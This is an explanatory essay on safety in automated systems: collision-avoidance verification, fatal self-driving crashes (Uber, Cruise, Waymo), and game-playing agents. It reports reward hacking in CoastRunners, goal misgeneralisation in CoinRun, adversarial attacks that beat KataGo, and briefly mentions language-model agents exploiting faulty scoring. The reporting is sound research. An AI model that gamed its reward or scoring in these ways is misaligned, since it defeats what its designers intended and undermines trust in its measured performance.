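A proof can cover every encounter within stated limits, while simulations test only the encounters that someone generates. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, including the computer scientist André Platzer, worked out the relative positions and movements of two aircraft for which the advice of ACAS X is safe under a precise set of assumptions. They verified the result with theorem-proving methods for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions such as a new advisory.

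A simplified calculation illustrates such a safe region. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives a "Climb" advisory 20 seconds before it meets an intruder. The pilot responds after 5 seconds, and the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of *g* until it is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. It has gained about 336 feet when it meets the intruder. If safety requires a vertical gap of 100 feet, the advisory is safe against any intruder in level flight that starts no more than 236 feet above the aircraft.

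The guarantee depends on the intruder's behaviour. An intruder that starts 200 feet above and stays level will pass 136 feet below the climbing aircraft. If it starts to climb at 600 feet a minute when the pilot responds, it gains 150 feet and the gap shrinks to 14 feet. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) criticises earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X for severely restricting the intruder's manoeuvres. The paper instead treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder also makes decisions.

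*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), by Jeannin's group, also compares its theorem with the real system and discusses cases where the advisory in the version of ACAS X they examined conflicted with the theorem. Such a conflict may not be a defect. The table minimises average cost, so it can accept a small risk in an unlikely case to avoid many needless alerts, while the theorem requires safety in every case that its assumptions allow. A later advisory may also correct an earlier one, and the 2016 paper extends the proofs to sequences of advisories. Engineers therefore have to examine each conflict, but they can use the proof to find conflicts in states that random simulation might never reach.

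### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, recommends turns. Its table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It uses the distance, angles and speeds to compute a score for each of five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the option with the lowest score.

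Unlike a table, which has a finite number of entries, a network also gives an answer for every point in between. Earlier versions of the system were tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can check whole ranges of inputs at once.

Each of the 300 internal units in one of these networks calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Knowing which units output zero would reduce the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units with two possibilities each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to disagree, then corrects the mismatch, and considers the two possibilities separately only if the same unit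 repeatedly needs correcting. After it had split about 10% of the units in this way, the limits on the remaining units often determined which possibility applied to them. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

The researchers tested ten properties, some on many networks and others on a single one. They proved that all 42 networks tested on one property never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Another property required a good score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

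It also found violations. For one network, it produced an input where the advice was inconsistent with the original table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow, failed for 35 networks. The researchers decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so the property as written did not match what the designers wanted.

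Small changes in the input can also alter a network's advice. For two of five inputs to one network, a change of 0.05 was enough to do so. For the other three, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the input values altered the advice.

The program rounds numbers to save time, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed. The proofs also show only that the networks give the expected advice. *Reluplex* suggests combining its method with the work of Jeannin's group to find out whether following that advice prevents a collision. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases grows exponentially with network size, although Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

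### The Washington collision and the rollout

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The jet carried TCAS II, and its crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. Pilots are trained not to manoeuvre in response to this warning. The system then gave no instruction to climb or descend because, to avoid nuisance alerts, it suppresses these instructions when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet.

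Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with other equipment for the investigation:

| Change | Result compared with the existing TCAS II |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with its current altitude limits | Traffic warning 8 seconds earlier, but no instruction to manoeuvre |
| TCAS II on the jet, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with instructions allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
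| ACAS Xr, the unfinished helicopter version, on the helicopter | Risk more than 50% lower, with the jet's limits unchanged |

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa alone would have left the crew without an instruction, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits. Lowering the limit would have helped even with the TCAS logic. The simulations assumed that pilots obey an instruction after 5 seconds. They covered only this encounter, with varied sensor errors, so they do not measure how many needless alerts a lower limit would cause during ordinary landings. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible before requiring it.

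RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, completed the standards for ACAS Xa in 2018, but no airline was using the system by January 2026. European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify for Europe. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, but manufacturers can keep building existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch. As a result, the evidence that ACAS Xa is safe comes from simulations, tests and proofs, not from routine airline service. The standards for ACAS Xr were still in draft in January 2026.

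The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and that operators retrofit existing ones. It also wants a requirement for ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X uses this data to track those aircraft. In February 2026, the NTSB told lawmakers that a proposed law, the ALERT Act, would not implement many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In.

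## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

A self-driving car combines prediction with planning. Its software usually works in four stages, which it repeats many times a second. It detects and classifies the objects around the car, predicts where each one will go, plans a path that avoids them, and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow that path. Unlike ACAS X, which only has to avoid other aircraft, a car has to deal with lorries, cyclists, pedestrians and rubbish on the road, and its predictions depend on which of these it has detected.

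The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how a test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018 processed and responded to its surroundings. The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the label to assign most objects a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

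Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so an early error can cause a crash even if every later stage works correctly. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second is 60 metres from a woman. She is 4 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second. The car will reach her in 3 seconds, when she will have walked 4.2 metres and stepped in front of it. But if the software has only her present position, it will predict that she stays 4 metres from the lane, and the planner, working correctly from that prediction, will not brake.

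### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

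| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
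| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The car had detected the woman in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. With only one position, it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would follow her lane rather than cross the road.

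A correct label alone would not have ensured that the software predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it had continuously labelled them as pedestrians. Uber's safety drivers said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained them for it.

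Discarding the woman's past positions when her label changed looks like a worse design fault than mislabelling her. Developers have to expect some wrong labels, especially for someone pushing a bicycle at night. A record of her positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever label the software gave her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history when a label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her.

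### One second without braking

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for any situation that required harder braking than the system's normal limits. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real, and the safety driver could take over. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Setting the threshold of a predictive model involves the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms.

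After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The delay was only part of the problem. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second, with a maximum of 7 metres per second squared. The speeds in the NTSB's timeline allow a rough calculation of what would have happened if braking had started 1.2 seconds before the impact:

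- Under the original limit on the build-up, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.
- Under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The calculation suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which normally keeps the ride smooth, also applied in an emergency. The calculation ignores any delay in the brakes and the chance that the pedestrian would have got clear of a slower car.

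The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its system. But the British organisation Thatcham Research tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

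### The safety driver

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies that its software could not. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The software did not warn her when the braking delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act.

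The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid her. It names the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

Her inattention was a foreseeable risk, however. Research in aviation, shipping and industry has found that people are poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system and get worse as the failures become rarer, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. As the software improved, the safety driver would have less to do and be less likely to notice a failure.

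Uber had also removed a safeguard against driver inattention. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

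### San Francisco, 2023

By 2023, Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, was carrying passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver. On the evening of 2 October, a woman crossed a junction against the signal and stopped in the lane next to a Cruise car. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

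Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports together, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. A commentary from Stanford CIS (2024) points out the heavy redactions and notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

Before the first impact, the Cruise car had correctly identified both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either path would cross its own, not whether the Nissan might hit her and throw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, which was the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when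 it hit her. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. It did not calculate how much braking earlier would have reduced her injuries.

What happened next was avoidable, and it took two errors:

1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, so the software had a wrong position for her. It concluded that something had hit the side of the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision called for the car to pull over in the outermost lane.
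2. The car was already in the outermost lane. The edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place and moved the car forward.

The car reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its software treated a difference in one wheel's rotation as a vehicle fault. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

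Pulling over is normally safer than blocking traffic, so Cruise had made it a standard response. But it is dangerous when someone is under the car, so the software needed strong evidence that nobody was there before pulling over. The wrong position was enough to cause the dragging in San Francisco. Changing labels, which led to the wrong prediction in Tempe, made no difference to the dragging because Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

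### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director messaged colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees, including some who took part in that day's meetings with regulators, knew this before the meetings began. According to Quinn Emanuel, those employees played or tried to play regulators a 45-second video that showed the car dragging the woman, but did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

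Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees had set out to mislead them. That finding is limited because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and the firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the California Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation also could not determine what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening.

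The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the department gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Regulators depend heavily on companies for evidence about such incidents, because the companies own the sensor data and the software needed to interpret them.

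### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also carries passengers without a safety driver. Its recalls are software updates filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Several involved faults in different stages of the driving software. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes because the software mispredicted the movement of the truck, which was being towed at an odd angle. In 2024, a car hit a telephone pole, and in 2025 Waymo recalled its software over collisions with gates and chains.

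Waymo cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses, without hitting anyone. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. In the autumn of 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar violations, some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began investigating that collision.

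Repeated violations after an update suggest that the first fix did not cover all the situations where the fault occurred. They also show a gap in crash statistics, which leave out cases where a car illegally passes a school bus but no child steps into its path.

### Crash rates and the miles they require

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of fault. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even a 39% reduction would be substantial.

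The authors worked for Waymo, but the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can check much of the data because companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The human benchmark is less certain, because many minor injury crashes are never reported to the police and researchers have to estimate how many. If the police miss 32% of them, a figure that NHTSA has used, the true human rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one. An 80% reduction measured against the adjusted rate would still be about 71% against the recorded rate.

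Deaths are much harder to assess. If a car causes deaths at a rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below *λ* per mile, a company needs about *n* = 3/*λ* miles without a death. If the rate were *λ*, the probability of driving that far without a death would be only 5%. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the think tank RAND, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles without a death. For injury crashes, at an assumed rate of 3 per million miles, the same formula gives 1 million miles without a crash of that kind.

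Estimating a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within about 20% requires roughly 96 events, which would take 8.8 billion miles for deaths at the human rate but only 32 million for the injury crashes. At the human rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 deaths on average, so zero deaths would be more likely than not even if the cars were only as safe as human drivers. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo's injury figures are good evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes on the roads studied, but they cannot show how the cars compare on deaths.

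### How narrow are these systems?

In 2018, Uber's software predicted movement using goals that engineers had assigned to each type of object. By 2023, Cruise's car used a single deep-learning model to predict movement from tracked objects and their surroundings. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Waymo driving model with several connected parts. One part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for quick reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third part that predicts how other road users will move and proposes a path. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

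Such a car still only steers, accelerates and brakes, but it has learned from a broad range of data. This general training may help it recognise situations that no engineer listed, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, but it also makes it harder to say which situations the developers have tested. Investigators could trace Uber's Tempe crash to particular rules about labels, goals and history. When one learned model replaces several stages, there may be no such rule to find, so investigators depend more on replaying the scene with small changes to see what alters the result.

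## Game-playing agents: a boat race, CoinRun and KataGo

Games are useful for finding out why an agent, a system that chooses actions, behaves badly, because researchers can replay a game millions of times and change one detail at a time. In a boat race, an agent collected points instead of finishing because its reward was wrong. In a platform game called CoinRun, agents were correctly rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to run to the end of the level instead. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

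### The boat race

Most people who play the video game CoastRunners try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI researchers trained an RL agent on the game, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

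A calculation with invented numbers shows why more training would not have helped. Suppose the course takes 10 time steps and offers 2 points in each, after which the race ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing earns

$$2\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{9}) = 2 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{10}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 13.0$$

The lagoon is 2 steps from the start, and each lap there takes one step and earns 3 points. Driving to the lagoon and circling for ever earns

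$$2 + 2 \times 0.9 + 0.9^{2} \times \frac{3}{1 - 0.9} = 28.1$$

Circling is therefore the better policy under this reward. Even if each lap of the lagoon earned only 1 point, circling would still be better for any discount factor above about 0.92, because finishing the race ends the supply of points.

A large enough bonus for finishing would solve the problem. In the first version of the example, a bonus paid one step after the last target would have to exceed 43 points, more than twice the value of all the targets on the course. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus would have to exceed 308 points. A designer who chose the bonus by intuition could easily set it too low.

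There is a more reliable fix. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. To make it so, the designer gives each state a number Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and adds this amount for every move from state *s* to state *s′*:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

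The boat gains points as it moves forward and loses them as it turns back, so circling earns nothing. Over a whole race, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero once the race is over, the total depends only on where the boat started, so every policy receives the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The method works only if the main reward already reflects the goal, for example by giving points for finishing.

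People often can't write the goal down so neatly. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It warned that with the last approach, an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road carries only a small penalty, then apply the same penalty where leaving the road is dangerous.

### When a proxy reward is safe to optimise

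Researchers call a reward that stands in for the one the designers really want a proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked under what conditions an improvement in the proxy can never make the true result worse. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, that the two functions rank in opposite order:

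$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

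That condition matters because the proxy can rank a worse policy higher if the robot may also decide at random. For example, the robot could toss a coin each day, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This earns an average of 0.5 points a day under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy but 1 for the owner, so the proxy ranks it below the coin-toss policy even though it is better for the owner.

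Skalse and colleagues prove that, once random policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. The proof covers decision problems with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action.

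The result is more favorable for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, some useful proxy differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. The proof does not show whether a particular proxy is unhackable. RL programs also commonly choose actions with some randomness during training, so the first result is closer to practice.

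Both results concern what could go wrong, but Skalse and colleagues note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that training would never come across. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. They also say that people have usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. They advise restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation, and validating the trained policy before using it.

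*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition that fits the boat race better. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that scores highest on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Among ordinary players, hitting targets correlates with progress along the course, and only an agent that optimises hard for the score finds the lagoon. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that, under certain assumptions, reward functions corrected by its method are not hackable. Agents built on language models also exploit faulty scoring, and *CheatBench* (2026) is designed to measure this.

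### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of each level, and the coin, which is the only reward, is at the far right. The level ends when the agent collects the coin, is killed by hitting an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

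In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin in its usual place. The agents learned to complete the levels reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places the agents could reach, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

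The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in the new conditions but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have lost its competence. This difference matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that fails to act sensibly.

The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of the failure, because an agent can hit a coin just by running through the level. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference came from avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after missing it.

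Langosco's team also tested which goal the agents had learned. The agents' behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates each state's value, the *V(s)* of the Bellman equation. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

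Varying the training levels largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze game where an agent had to find cheese, Langosco's team had to vary the cheese's position over a large area before the agent stopped relying on its location.

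These results also show that a high training score is weak evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal. Suppose the coin is placed randomly in 2% of training levels and at the end in the rest. An agent that ignores the coin but survives every level would still earn 99% of the available reward if it hit 55.5% of the randomly placed coins by accident. Testing it on new levels with the coin at the end would not reveal that it ignores the coin.

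### Why CoinRun is not a case of reward misspecification

CoinRun gave reward only for collecting the coin, in both training and the test, so an agent that ran past the coin scored badly on the reward its designers had chosen. The boat agent scored better than people on its reward, but that reward did not match what its designers wanted.

Rewriting the CoinRun reward would not have helped, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward as long as the coin was always at the end of the level. When two goals earn the same reward, Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce whichever is easier to learn, and a direction is probably easier to learn than the appearance of a coin.

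This can happen even when the two goals don't match perfectly. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers gave it levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

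Designers choose the training levels as well as the reward, so poorly chosen levels could also be called a kind of misspecification. This is largely a question of terminology, but distinguishing a bad reward from bad levels helps engineers identify what to change, which was the reward in the boat race and the levels in CoinRun.

### KataGo and its adversaries

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, then searches through possible continuations. The search is limited to a set number of "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially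 Robust?* that a December 2023 version needs at least 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo. Under their threat model, the attacker can make only legal moves. It can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the network's weights. KataGo stays fixed, so it does not learn from its defeats.

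The adversary trained by playing against KataGo instead of itself, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions, because it would have lost every game against the strongest one, and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won on a technicality in the computer scoring rules, which gave KataGo no points for an area that still contained enemy stones, even if those stones were doomed. The adversary left such stones on the board, and when KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, which ended the game. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

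The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

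More search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of games. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. The results are circular, as in rock, paper, scissors. Researchers had hoped that self-play would prevent weaknesses like KataGo's, because an idealised form of it leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

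Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned the method. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Exploiting KataGo is a different skill from ordinary strength at Go. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports on a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and more time so that the contest would be roughly equal.

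Other players have since used the ring attack against several other strong programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker may therefore be able to develop a method on an open program and use it on a closed one.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary started winning again with a slightly different ring.

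Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They tried this because a network focused on small neighbourhoods might have trouble recognising a large ring.

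The table gives the results against ring attacks. The figure of 27% comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
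| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries received different amounts of training. Each defended program still lost a large share of games to a newly trained adversary, but the defences did make attacks harder. An adversary trained from an early starting point beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

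The team also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

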